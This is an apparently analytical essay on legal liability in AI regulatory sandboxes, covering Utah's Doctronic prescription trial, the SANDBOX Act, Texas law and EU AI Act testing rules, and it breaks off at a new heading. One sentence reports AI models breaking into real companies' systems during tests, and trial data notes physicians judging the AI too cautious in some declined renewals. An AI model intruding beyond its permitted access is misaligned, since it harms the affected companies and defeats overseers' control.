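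The policy commits the insurer to pay certain claims if the company is liable, but courts decide whether it is liable and by what standard. Exclusions could matter a great deal. An executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company told Medical Economics (2025) that some new policies may distinguish between FDA-approved and experimental tools. According to Bressman, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model by April 2026.

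The Office states that companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves, before enrolling any patient. The agreement signed in October has no such clause and requires only that Doctronic have adequate "financial resources". Self-insurance does little to solve the judgment-proof problem, because a start-up that insures itself can pay only what it has. California at least sets a $5 million minimum for self-driving tests, so victims know how much money should be available.

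### A wrong renewal in phase one

In this invented case, a 64-year-old woman takes metformin for diabetes. The kidneys clear metformin, so it can build up dangerously if they fail. During a hospital stay, a doctor finds that her kidneys are failing and tells her to stop taking metformin, but nobody cancels the prescription. A month later she forgets this advice and asks Doctronic for a renewal, mentioning the hospital stay. The software finds a prescription that still looks current, does not ask about kidney tests and recommends 90 more days. A Doctronic physician approves the renewal, and she ends up in intensive care.

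Metformin is on Doctronic's list. The Office wrote in its May memorandum that the list excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same document it gave metformin as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant.

Her clearest claim is malpractice against the reviewing physician, who had to use the care of a reasonably competent doctor. The physician probably should have asked about a recent hospital stay with no test results. The physician could reply that doctors often renew prescriptions without looking at recent tests, and the Office's memorandum supports this. Common practice carries more weight in malpractice cases than in most negligence cases. The physician did more than lend a name, so Schedule A probably offers no protection, and the Division could impose discipline.

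She could also sue Doctronic. The company is generally liable for the physician's malpractice if the physician is an employee, but if the physician is a contractor, she may have to rely more on Doctronic's own carelessness. She has good evidence of it, because the agreement requires the software to ask about "appropriate surveillance laboratory tests". Breaking the agreement is not negligence per se, but the company would struggle to explain why it skipped a safeguard it had proposed. The breach would also put Utah's forbearance at risk.

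The patient's claims against other defendants are weaker. The hospital might share the blame if its staff should have cancelled the prescription. The pharmacist knew that an AI had generated the renewal and could have queried it, but may have had no reason to. Her usual doctor may not have known about the renewal, since the agreement does not require Doctronic to inform the original prescriber. A claim against the state would probably fail. Doctronic would also argue that the patient asked for a drug she had been told to stop taking, and a court could reduce her damages for that.

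### The same error in phase three

In phase three, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy. A physician might review it in the monthly sample, but the chance is at most one in ten, and the patient might already be in hospital by then.

The named prescriber never saw the patient's case. Schedule A protects the physician from discipline, but the patient can still sue. She could argue that the physician was careless to lend a name to decisions nobody checked, or to approve the rules the software followed. The physician would answer that there was no doctor–patient relationship and that the state had approved the arrangement. The Office describes the named physician as "an accountable practitioner behind every order", which would help the patient's case. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

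Doctronic would be the main defendant in a lawsuit over a renewal. The AI cannot be sued because it is not a legal person. A court could compare the renewal with what a competent physician would have done, or it could consider whether the company took reasonable care in designing, testing and monitoring the software.

The choice of standard could decide the case. Suppose Doctronic proves that its software misses a warning sign in one of every 2,000 renewals, and that physicians miss one in every 1,000. Under the physician's standard, the patient can still win, because a good average record does not excuse a doctor who was careless with one patient. If the court looks only at the company's design and testing, Doctronic can argue that releasing software safer than doctors was reasonable. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would bring the two approaches closer, since a clear failure to perform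 safely would be enough to reach a jury. A product liability claim would be harder, because Doctronic's AI is not part of a physical object.

There is a good case for applying the physician's standard. Utah's telehealth law holds providers to the same standards of practice as traditional care, and the agreement applies most of that law to Doctronic's AI and makes no exception for this requirement. The Office wrote in its memorandum that Doctronic is in practice exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It would also be odd for patients to lose protection because the company had removed the doctor.

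However, malpractice law developed for licensed professionals, and a contract between a company and the state does not determine how courts decide a patient's claim. Mello told Marketplace that the courts had not worked out whether the company bears a doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". She also noted that most of the medicines in the trial are low-risk.

### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

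On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the Office to suspend the trial immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision in which a doctor adjusts doses and looks for side effects, and that patients who renew without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

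The Office and the Division refused the board's request the next day. Their directors replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the trial before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and that letters like the board's should come out of public meetings. They also invited it to review the data and future proposals.

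The point about physician approval is a reasonable answer to a request for immediate suspension, but the board's concerns apply mainly to the later phases. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It argued that agreement between an AI and its reviewers does not establish that the AI is safe without them, and that liability questions remained unresolved. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. If reviewers have this bias, their approval is a weaker safeguard in phase one and weaker evidence for moving to phase two. The Tempe crash showed a similar problem with people who monitor automation.

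The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals are often not careful either. Utah pharmacists can already issue some emergency refills from their own records, and busy clinics approve requests with little individual review. The Office cited an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. But it conceded that the comparison with emergency care and pharmacists was incomplete, because staff in those settings have information that a text conversation does not provide, and because up-to-date records matter most for chronic disease.

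Sixteen days after the board's letter, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and adding questions and physician visits for blood thinners. It cited concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public. It also considered requiring access to each patient's medical record, which might have revealed the kidney failure in the example, but chose to encourage access instead, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care doctor. As with Upstart, outside pressure seems to have produced some of the safeguards, although the state's power to amend the agreement made them easier to impose.

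### The trial data and the end of the first term

Before launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. The study did not test renewals, and the company's founders were among its authors.

Results from the first five months of the trial came out in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

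This means that out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, the first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither physician. The 97% figure somewhat overstates the system's performance because the second physician apparently saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

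Referring too many cases to physicians is safer than approving too many, but Doctronic has to pay a physician to review each case the AI refers. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might be an improvement, since a patient who cannot get a needed medicine is also at risk, but it would make the earlier safety results less informative.

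About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analysis, using a published risk scale, rated none of the disagreements between its AI and physicians above minor to moderate risk. The Office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months into the partnership, the trial was still in phase one, so there were no results from renewals issued without a physician's approval.

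The agreement's 12 months ended in late October 2026. Doctronic could request an extension of up to 12 months, and the Office has said that continuing would require a new decision. No extension appears to have been announced by early December 2026, and it is unclear from the public record whether the Office granted one. Without an extension, Doctronic no longer has the Division's promise. It could perhaps continue if a physician approved every prescription renewal, since a licensed person would then make the final decision, but renewals by the AI alone would again expose it to enforcement for unlicensed practice.

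## The SANDBOX Act and the Texas sandbox law

Utah could relax only its own rules for Doctronic, so the company still depends on the FDA choosing not to intervene. On 10 September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* to offer AI companies similar relief from federal rules. Congress has not passed it. Texas's own AI sandbox law has been in force since January 2026.

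### How the SANDBOX Act would work

Under the SANDBOX Act, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme. Any company under federal jurisdiction could apply if it had a business in the United States or planned to set one up. It would name each rule it wanted relief from and explain why the benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. Relief could cover agencies' rules and guidance, but not the statutes behind them. The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises the executive branch, found no apparent limit on how many rules one application could cover.

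The office's director would send the application to every agency that enforces one of the rules, and each agency would have 90 days, or 120 with an extension, to decide the part that concerns its own rules. Each agency would weigh the benefits, which could be as modest as making the applicant's business more efficient, against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices. Economic damage here means only "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", so an unfairly refused loan might not count.

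An agency that refused a waiver would have to give detailed reasons. The company could appeal to the director, who could overrule the agency. The director could also propose waivers without a company's request, and would apparently decide whether to grant them if an agency refused. The programme's stated purposes are AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation. They do not include safety, although the director would have to consider whether an appeal had addressed the agency's concerns.

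If an agency missed its deadline, the director would presume that it did not object. Public Citizen described this as automatic approval, a slight overstatement because the director "may proceed" but does not have to. The company would also need a written agreement with the director and the agency before the waiver took effect. A more serious problem is that the agreement has to cover only the risks listed in the agency's written decision. An agency that stayed silent would have listed none, so the agreement might contain no specific safeguards.

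Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to renew it unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the agreement and not corrected the breach. A poor safety record would therefore block renewal only if the director treated it as a material change or an uncorrected breach.

The company would have 72 hours to report any incident that harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive practice. California allows ten days for reports on self-driving cars. The 72 hours would start when the incident occurs, even if the company does not yet know about it. If a wrong prescription renewal made a patient ill three weeks later, the company could miss the deadline without knowing that anything had happened.

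### Which enforcement would stop

The table shows what could still happen to a company that kept to its agreement.

| Action against the company | Possible during the waiver? |
|---|---|
| Criminal or civil enforcement of a waived rule | No |
| Agency fines, or suspension or loss of a licence, for breaking a waived rule | No |
| Criminal charges that the waiver does not expressly cover | Yes |
| Enforcement of federal statutes, and of rules outside the waiver | Yes |
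| State enforcement of state law | Yes |
| Consumers' existing claims for actual damages or a court order | Yes |

The SANDBOX Act ties its protection to the period of the waiver, so an agency might argue that it could wait until the waiver ended and then punish the company for what it did during that period. The company would reply that it could not have broken a rule that was waived at the time. The Texas law avoids this dispute by protecting companies for violations that occur during the test, no matter when officials try to act on them.

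Actual damages compensate for a proven loss. The bill does not expressly preserve punitive damages or the fixed sums that some statutes award without proof of loss. It also preserves only consumers' claims, and a bystander such as the cyclist hit by the delivery robot is not obviously a consumer. However, her claim rests mainly on state law, which the waiver would not affect.

### What a surviving claim is worth

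Suppose a federal agency requires a person to check before a bank's software freezes an account, and a bank obtains a waiver from this rule. The software wrongly freezes a customer's account, her rent payment fails, and her landlord charges her $75. She can still sue the bank for breach of contract, because the contract does not depend on the rule.

She may also want to sue the bank for breaking the rule itself, under a statute that lets consumers do so. The bank would argue that she still has a right to sue but that it broke no rule, because the agency had waived the rule. She would argue that Congress preserved existing claims so that a waiver could not defeat them. Her reading seems better, because companies would also have to tell the public that they are "not immune from existing civil liability". But the bank's reading is plausible, and the drafters could easily have made the point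 clear.

As Allen and Tran warn, she could no longer use a breach of the rule to prove carelessness in a negligence claim. But the bank would have had to list the foreseeable risks in its application, and if it had listed wrongful freezes, it could hardly claim later that it had not foreseen them. The director's annual reports to Congress would include the applications, though the bank could keep trade secrets from the public.

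None of this helps much with a loss of $75, because few people sue over that amount. When many people each lose a little, Shavell's analysis favours public enforcement over lawsuits, but the waiver suspends that enforcement.

### The Texas programme

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* created a sandbox and set new duties for people who develop or use AI in the state. The sandbox rules are in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). A company needs approval from the state's Department of Information Resources and from every agency that would normally regulate its product. A test can last up to 36 months, and the department can extend it for good cause, with no stated limit.

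Unlike the federal bill, the Texas law lets officials waive statutes as well as agency rules. During the test, the attorney general cannot bring charges for breaking a waived law, and state agencies cannot impose fines or take away licences over it.

Officials cannot waive the Texas act's core duties. These include bans on building or using AI systems with the intention of discriminating unlawfully, or of encouraging people to commit crimes or harm themselves or others. Government agencies must also tell people when they are dealing with AI. The protection is limited because most of these bans depend on intent, so a company that carelessly released a dangerous system would probably break none of them. Private citizens also cannot sue under them.

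The sandbox chapter has no clause on injured people's lawsuits. Its limits on enforcement apply only to the attorney general and state agencies, so an injured person can still sue. However, nothing expressly preserves a claim that rests on a waived law. Texas also sets no deadline for reporting accidents. Participants report quarterly on performance, risks and user feedback, and an agency can recommend removing a system that poses an undue risk to the public.

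As of early December 2026, no company appears to have announced that it had joined the programme. The department must report the number of participants testing systems to the legislature each year, so an official count should follow.

### Legal certainty and evidence for better rules

Supporters of the SANDBOX Act value it mainly for the legal certainty it would give companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework* quotes the chip designer Arm as saying that a transparent waiver process "reduces uncertainty that slows innovation". *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, by the law firm Steptoe, compares the bill to a government-wide enforcement discretion programme and calls it a potentially powerful tool for heavily regulated industries.

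A statutory waiver would be firmer than Upstart's letters, which one agency wrote and could withdraw. But companies would still be subject to the underlying federal statutes and the laws of fifty states, so they would get less certainty than Arm's statement suggests.

The other main argument is that waivers would show which rules are worth keeping. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, compares the process to clinical trials for regulations. Every year, the director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress could vote on the list under a fast-track procedure.

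This idea is attractive because agencies often know little about what a rule achieves. But the bill does not require a comparison like the one in a clinical trial, between treated patients and similar untreated patients. Companies would volunteer, choose which rules to have waived and report their own results. A small test would also miss rare harms, as Doctronic's first 250 renewals could. The director could recommend repealing a rule "for any reason", regardless of the test results. Requiring a comparison with similar companies that still followed the rule would make the evidence much more useful.

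### Accountability and political favours

In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which argues that the bill uses innovation as cover for broad federal deregulation. In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, Goodwin, policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, objects that a White House office could give individual businesses exemptions as "political favors" with little oversight.

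Cruz replied that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would have to follow the same laws as everyone else, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). Companies would still have to follow statutes, but not the waived rules, and waiving rules is the purpose of the bill.

The bill contains better answers to Goodwin. The director would have to publish the criteria for assessing risks, name every participant in an annual report to Congress, and let any company apply to use a waiver that the director had proposed. Courts could review an agency's decision. These measures would make favouritism easier to detect, but mostly after the company had its waiver. Outsiders would have no right to comment on an individual application, whereas the CFPB's short-lived 2025 policy gave the public 60 days to comment and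 invited competitors to apply. Adding a comment period and an invitation to competitors to the bill would not weaken the legal certainty its supporters want.

### AI sandboxes for financial firms

A bill for financial firms has advanced further. Representative French Hill, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, introduced the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* in July 2025, and two of its sponsors are Democrats. According to the law firm Orrick (2025), a financial firm would name the regulations or statutes it wanted regulators to waive or modify and propose another way to fulfil the purpose of those rules. If the regulator approved, the firm could operate under that alternative.

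Patrick Woodall of Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticizes the bill in *Sandbox or Quicksand* (2026). Regulators would have to approve a project if it was "more likely than not" to meet the criteria, and Woodall thinks firms could meet them simply by describing their plans. Because statutes can be waived, a lender could ask for a full exemption from fair lending law. Regulators would keep their powers against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe banking. But they would generally need a court order based on "immediate danger" to stop a project for endangering customers, although the House version also lets them act directly against irreparable harm.

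Supporters can reasonably reply that the alternative must fulfil the purpose of the original rule. A lender excused from a paperwork rule might instead have to run regular tests for discrimination, which could protect borrowers better. Hill argued in committee, according to Mass Insider (2026), that such tools let regulators and innovators learn together. But the quality of the alternative would depend on the regulator, and the CFPB has recently been reducing its enforcement for everyone.

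In July 2026, 78 organisations told Senate leaders in a letter that customers harmed under these waivers "would have little to no path for redress" (Americans for Financial Reform, *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill*, 2026). That warning is probably too broad, since Woodall's own detailed criticism concerns limits on regulators, not a ban on customers' lawsuits. It is more convincing where a customer's best claim rests on a waived statute, because without a clause like the one in Cruz's bill, she might have no claim under that statute.

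### Whether places compete to be lenient

Self-driving cars are a clear example of the competition in leniency that Tran and Allen fear. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars after the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where Governor Ducey welcomed them.

Competition is also part of the case for AI sandboxes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites Utah's earlier sandboxes and the more than fifty countries that have them for finance. According to Insurance Journal, a Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on the day Cruz introduced his bill about how Congress could help technology companies compete with China by lowering regulatory hurdles. The permitted periods have also grown, from 12 months plus an extension for Doctronic to 36 months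 in Texas and up to ten years in Cruz's bill. This growth is weak evidence of a race between governments, because the programmes differ in many ways and none of their designers appears to have lengthened a term to match a rival.

Companies also have reasons not to pick the place with the loosest rules. A state's waiver applies only within its borders, so it helps a company run an early test but not sell nationally. By 2019 dozens of companies held permits to test self-driving cars in California despite its insurance and reporting conditions, probably because they wanted its roads, engineers and customers. Governments also have some reason to be cautious, since their own residents bear most of the harm when a car or a medical system fails. That reason is weaker when a company tests online software, because the people harmed may live anywhere.

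Under the SANDBOX Act, each agency would decide requests about its own rules, so a company could not choose the most lenient agency, which Allen feared the 2016 financial bill would allow. But a company could appeal every refusal to the same White House office, so in practice the leniency of the whole programme could depend on that office's director.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

LegisLetter's *S. 2750* lists the SANDBOX Act's referral to Cruz's committee, on the day he introduced it, as the latest action, and no committee vote appears to have followed. In March 2026, Senator Mike Lee of Utah proposed a similar sandbox for all industries, and congress.wiki's *PIONEER Act* records no progress on it since.

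The House committee approved the financial bill by 33 votes to 19 in May 2026 and reported it to the full House in June, but the House does not appear to have voted on it. In July, senators included a matching section in the CLARITY Act, a much larger bill on cryptocurrency. The Senate voted 50 to 49 in favor of that bill in September, short of the 60 votes it needed to advance. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) considers passage unlikely.

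All these bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Cruz and Hill will lose their committee chairs. The financial bill is more likely to be reintroduced because it already has Democratic sponsors.

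## The EU AI Act's rules on damage during testing

Cruz's bill and the Texas law leave some doubt about whether an injured person could still sue over a waived rule. The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that sets common AI rules for its member states, settles part of that question. A company remains liable for damage it causes during testing, inside or outside an official sandbox, although only a sandbox can protect it from fines. An injured person's claim may still be weak, because the EU's new product liability rules do not clearly cover a system under test.

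### Protection from fines inside a sandbox

A company that enters an EU sandbox agrees with the authority running the sandbox on what it will develop or test, for how long and with what safeguards. Paragraph 12 of the original article on sandboxes, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, keeps the company liable under EU and national law for damage that its experiment causes to third parties. But authorities may not fine the company for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

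The protection can extend to other laws, such as data protection law, but only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on complying with it.

| Action against a company that keeps to its plan | Still possible? |
|---|---|
| Administrative fine under the AI Act | No |
| Administrative fine under another law whose authority helped to supervise and gave guidance | No |
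| Administrative fine under another law whose authority stayed out | Yes |
| Order to reduce a risk, or to suspend the test | Yes |
| Criminal charges | Yes |
| Injured person's claim for damages | Yes |

Because this is immunity from fines and not a waiver, an injured person can still point to a breach of the AI Act.

Paragraph 12 makes both "providers" and "prospective providers" liable, but its conditions for avoiding fines mention only prospective providers. A company that enters a sandbox to rework a product it already sells is arguably a provider. Lawmakers probably did not mean to exclude it from this protection, since they opened the sandboxes to both groups. The paragraph also does not mention deployers, so a hospital that hosts a test cannot be sure of the same protection.

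The protection from fines has limited value for a start-up. For most breaches, the maximum fine under the Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. Large companies face whichever figure is higher, but small ones face whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to extend the lower limit to somewhat larger firms. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so for now companies have few duties they could be fined for breaching.

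Data protection fines are a bigger threat because they can reach €20 million even for a small firm, although authorities must keep them proportionate. A start-up that tests on patient records therefore gains most if the data protection authority takes an active part. The amended Act requires sandbox authorities to involve the data protection authority whenever a system processes personal data, but the start-up is immune from these fines only if that authority also gives guidance.

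So removing the AI Act fine takes away only a small reason for a start-up to be careful. The authority can also withdraw the protection if the company departs from the plan. This resembles the conditional forbearance that gave the message-sorting start-up a stronger reason to keep its nurses.

### The Commission's detailed rules

The European Commission adopted detailed rules for the sandboxes on 10 November 2026 in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reprints the regulation's recitals, the paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. None of them concerns liability or fines, so paragraph 12 still governs both.

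Under one recital, finishing a sandbox does not count as official approval to sell the system and creates no presumption that it meets the Act's requirements. In court, a company could still offer its exit report, which the authority writes at the end, as evidence of care. But if the company presents the report as a certificate of safety, the injured person has a good reply in the recital. Bodies that later assess the product should nevertheless take the report "positively" into account.

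The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) proposed that participants remain responsible for obeying any EU law that the sandbox does not supervise. Authorities could suspend a project if the company breached its plan and nothing could reduce the risk. Companies from outside the EU would need a representative who could be held liable for their participation, so an injured person would not have to pursue a company abroad. The exit report would record serious incidents, but an authority would publish it only with the company's agreement, so a victim might not know that the most useful evidence existed.

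### Testing outside a sandbox

A company can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or sorts emergency patients. Article 60 of the Act governs these tests. Prighter, which represents foreign businesses in the EU, reprints the chapter that contains it.

The company writes a test plan and sends it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The company must register the test in an EU database and appoint qualified people to oversee it. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by up to six more. If a hospital or another deployer takes part, the company and the deployer sign an agreement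 that divides their responsibilities.

Participants have to give informed consent. The company must tell them the purpose and length of the test, any inconvenience it might cause, and how to ask someone to reverse or ignore the system's decision. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. They also receive the test's registration number and the company's contact details, which would help an injured participant find out whom to sue. Agreeing to take part does not mean giving up a claim for damages. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would defeat the test, but then it must not have any negative effect on the people involved.

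People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. This condition works well for a hiring test, because a recruiter can reconsider a rejected application. It protects people less when a decision quickly leads to physical harm.

The company must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. It must also reduce the risk at once or stop the test until it has done so.

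Article 60(9) makes the company liable under EU and national law for any damage caused during the test. The immunity from fines in Article 57(12) covers only sandbox participants, and Article 60 has no equivalent. A company that runs its own test outside a sandbox can therefore be fined even if it followed an approved plan, for example because its consent forms were defective.

Unlike California's rules for self-driving cars, the Act does not require a company in either setting to show that it could pay damages, so a European start-up with almost no money could test a triage system on hundreds of patients. The Act leaves this judgment-proof problem to national law and industry-specific rules.

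### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026, days before each member state had to have a sandbox running, the European Union moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The same regulation allowed the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to run a sandbox for the systems it supervises, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The regulation did not change paragraph 12, so the rule on damage and fines is the same as in 2024.

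The changes to testing outside sandboxes matter more for the risk of injury. Article 60 originally covered only uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit. It now also covers AI in several kinds of regulated product, including medical devices, lifts and toys. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the extension took effect on 2 August 2026.

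A new Article 60a covers products that have their own safety regimes, such as cars, aircraft, trains and industrial machinery. Member states may allow tests of high-risk AI in these products if they first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The company and the authority must agree on a test plan, and silence does not count as agreement. The framework must also include most of the conditions in Article 60, among them consent, oversight, incident reports and the company's liability for damage.

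The new article understandably leaves out the condition that people must be able to reverse the system's decisions, since nobody can reverse a car's failure to brake. But that condition roughly limited tests to those whose mistakes people could correct, and the tests now exempt from it are the ones most likely to kill someone. In its place, the framework must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and each country decides the details.

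Consent also offers little protection in these tests, because only participants are asked for it. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe, has not agreed to anything. Her protection would come from the plan, the company's fear of losing permission, and her right to damages.

### Why product liability may not cover a test

Both articles leave compensation to "applicable" liability law, so they preserve existing claims without creating new ones. The most helpful law for an injured person would be the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence.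 They must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm.

The directive applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after that date, and a manufacturer has a defence if it did neither. A company testing an AI system may have done neither, because the AI Act does not count real-world testing as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if the company meets all the conditions for the test.

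That definition applies only under the AI Act. The Product Liability Directive defines putting a product into service as its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, if the company has not already placed it on the market. A start-up that tests its software on real patients so that it can sell it later seems to fit the Directive's definition fairly well.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly broad view of the older directive in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital had ruined a donated kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid before the transplant. The regional authority that owned the hospital had made the fluid itself and never sold it, so it argued that it had not put the fluid into circulation, which was the test under the old law. The Court disagreed because the hospital had used the fluid in treating a patient.

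An injured patient therefore has a reasonable argument that the new directive covers a hospital test, and it may be stronger than the argument against. But no court has decided the point, and a patient who won it could still lose the case. In most member states, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Courts also judge whether a product is defective by the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a company could argue that participants who signed a form describing an experiment were entitled to expect less safety.

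If the directive does not apply, the person has to rely on national law and usually has to prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make that easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Calls for a new EU liability law have returned since AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

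National rules differ. German law generally requires fault, but it lets a victim rely on the breach of a law that protects people in her position, much as negligence per se does in the United States. French law makes the keeper of a thing liable for the harm it causes without proof of fault, though lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a thing. Two people injured in the same cross-border test could therefore have claims of very different strength.

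### A patient harmed in a hospital test

In this invented case, a start-up tests an AI system that sorts patients in a hospital's emergency department. A 58-year-old man arrives with an aching jaw and back, agrees to take part and receives a low priority rating, although he is having a heart attack. Under the test plan, the software must alert a nurse to recheck every low rating within 20 minutes, but three hours pass before anyone sees him. His heart never fully recovers, and his lost earnings and care costs total €900,000.

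Suppose the test runs inside a sandbox and the start-up has followed its plan. The software sent the alert, but the nurses were too busy to act on it. The authority can suspend the test but cannot fine the start-up under the AI Act. The patient can sue but would struggle to prove fault, because the company will show that an official agreed to its safeguards. His best reply would be evidence that the company knew something the authority did not, such as earlier cases in which the software had underrated the same symptoms.

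His claim against the hospital is simpler. The hospital owed him competent care whether or not it was hosting a test, and it left him waiting for three hours with a dangerous condition. It could argue that the software misled its staff, but they had explicit instructions to check.

Suppose instead that the start-up had switched off the alert because nurses complained about it. It would then have broken its plan and lost its immunity from fines. The patient would also have much better evidence of fault if he could get the plan and the software's records. National procedure determines whether he can, unless the Product Liability Directive's disclosure rules apply.

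Outside a sandbox, his claim for damages would be the same in both versions. The versions differ in what the authorities know and can do.

| | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox, under Article 60 |
|---|---|---|
| How the plan takes effect | The company and the authority agree it | The authority approves it, in some countries by not replying within 30 days |
| Fine under the AI Act if the company kept to the plan | No | Possible, if the company broke another rule |
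| Fine under other laws | Not if the responsible authority helped to supervise and gave guidance | Possible |
| Public information | An exit report, if the company and the authority agree to publish it | An entry in the EU database, but only if the company consents to making it public |
| Patient's claim for damages | Remains | Remains |

Approval by silence should carry little weight as evidence of care, because it is possible that nobody read the plan. The patient could also argue that the test broke the condition on reversing decisions. The start-up would reply that a nurse could change the rating at any moment. He would answer that changing the rating could not restore the three hours he had lost.

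If he won that argument, the test would not meet all the conditions in Article 60, so it would fall outside the AI Act's definition of testing. The start-up would find it harder to claim that it had not put the system into service, and his product liability claim would be stronger. Oddly, a company that breaks the rules of a test may therefore face strict liability, while one that follows them may face only a claim based on fault.

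If the patient wins but the start-up has only €300,000 and no insurance, he could recover at most a third of his loss from it, so the hospital's liability may matter more to him. He would be better off if the software counted as a medical device, as triage software often does, because EU law then requires compensation arrangements, such as insurance, for people injured in the trial.

### Whether the rule is too harsh on companies or on victims

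Some legal scholars argue that full liability will deter companies from entering sandboxes. A company that joins one tests an unfinished system on real people, shows officials its weaknesses in detail and still has to pay for any harm. In return, it avoids fines. The start-up with a turnover of €2 million would avoid a fine of up to €60,000 but could face a €900,000 claim from a single patient.

The objection needs some qualification, because the sandbox does not add to the company's liability. The company would owe the same damages if it ran the test by itself, and perhaps more if it sold the product, since strict liability would then clearly apply. The sandbox could still be less attractive than more laboratory work or a launch outside Europe, but that would be because it offers a small reward for a good deal of scrutiny. Faster product approval, free advice and access to data might attract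 companies without reducing victims' rights, and small firms will normally take part free of charge.

Critics on the other side argue that liability protects victims mostly in theory. The victim has to prove fault in a system that even its developer may not fully understand, perhaps without seeing the plan or the exit report, and then collect damages from a company that has no duty to carry insurance. Tran also fears that complying with sandbox rules will make a firm look careful. The criticism is strongest for bystanders, who do not receive the test's registration number and may never learn that they were part of an experiment.

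The two criticisms are compatible. When liability is uncertain, a company can fear a rare large award even though most victims cannot prove a case and receive no compensation. A cap on damages would reassure the company at the victim's expense. Compulsory insurance, or a fund that pays without proof of fault as some countries have for clinical trials, would help both, although someone would have to pay for it.

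### How far companies have used the sandboxes

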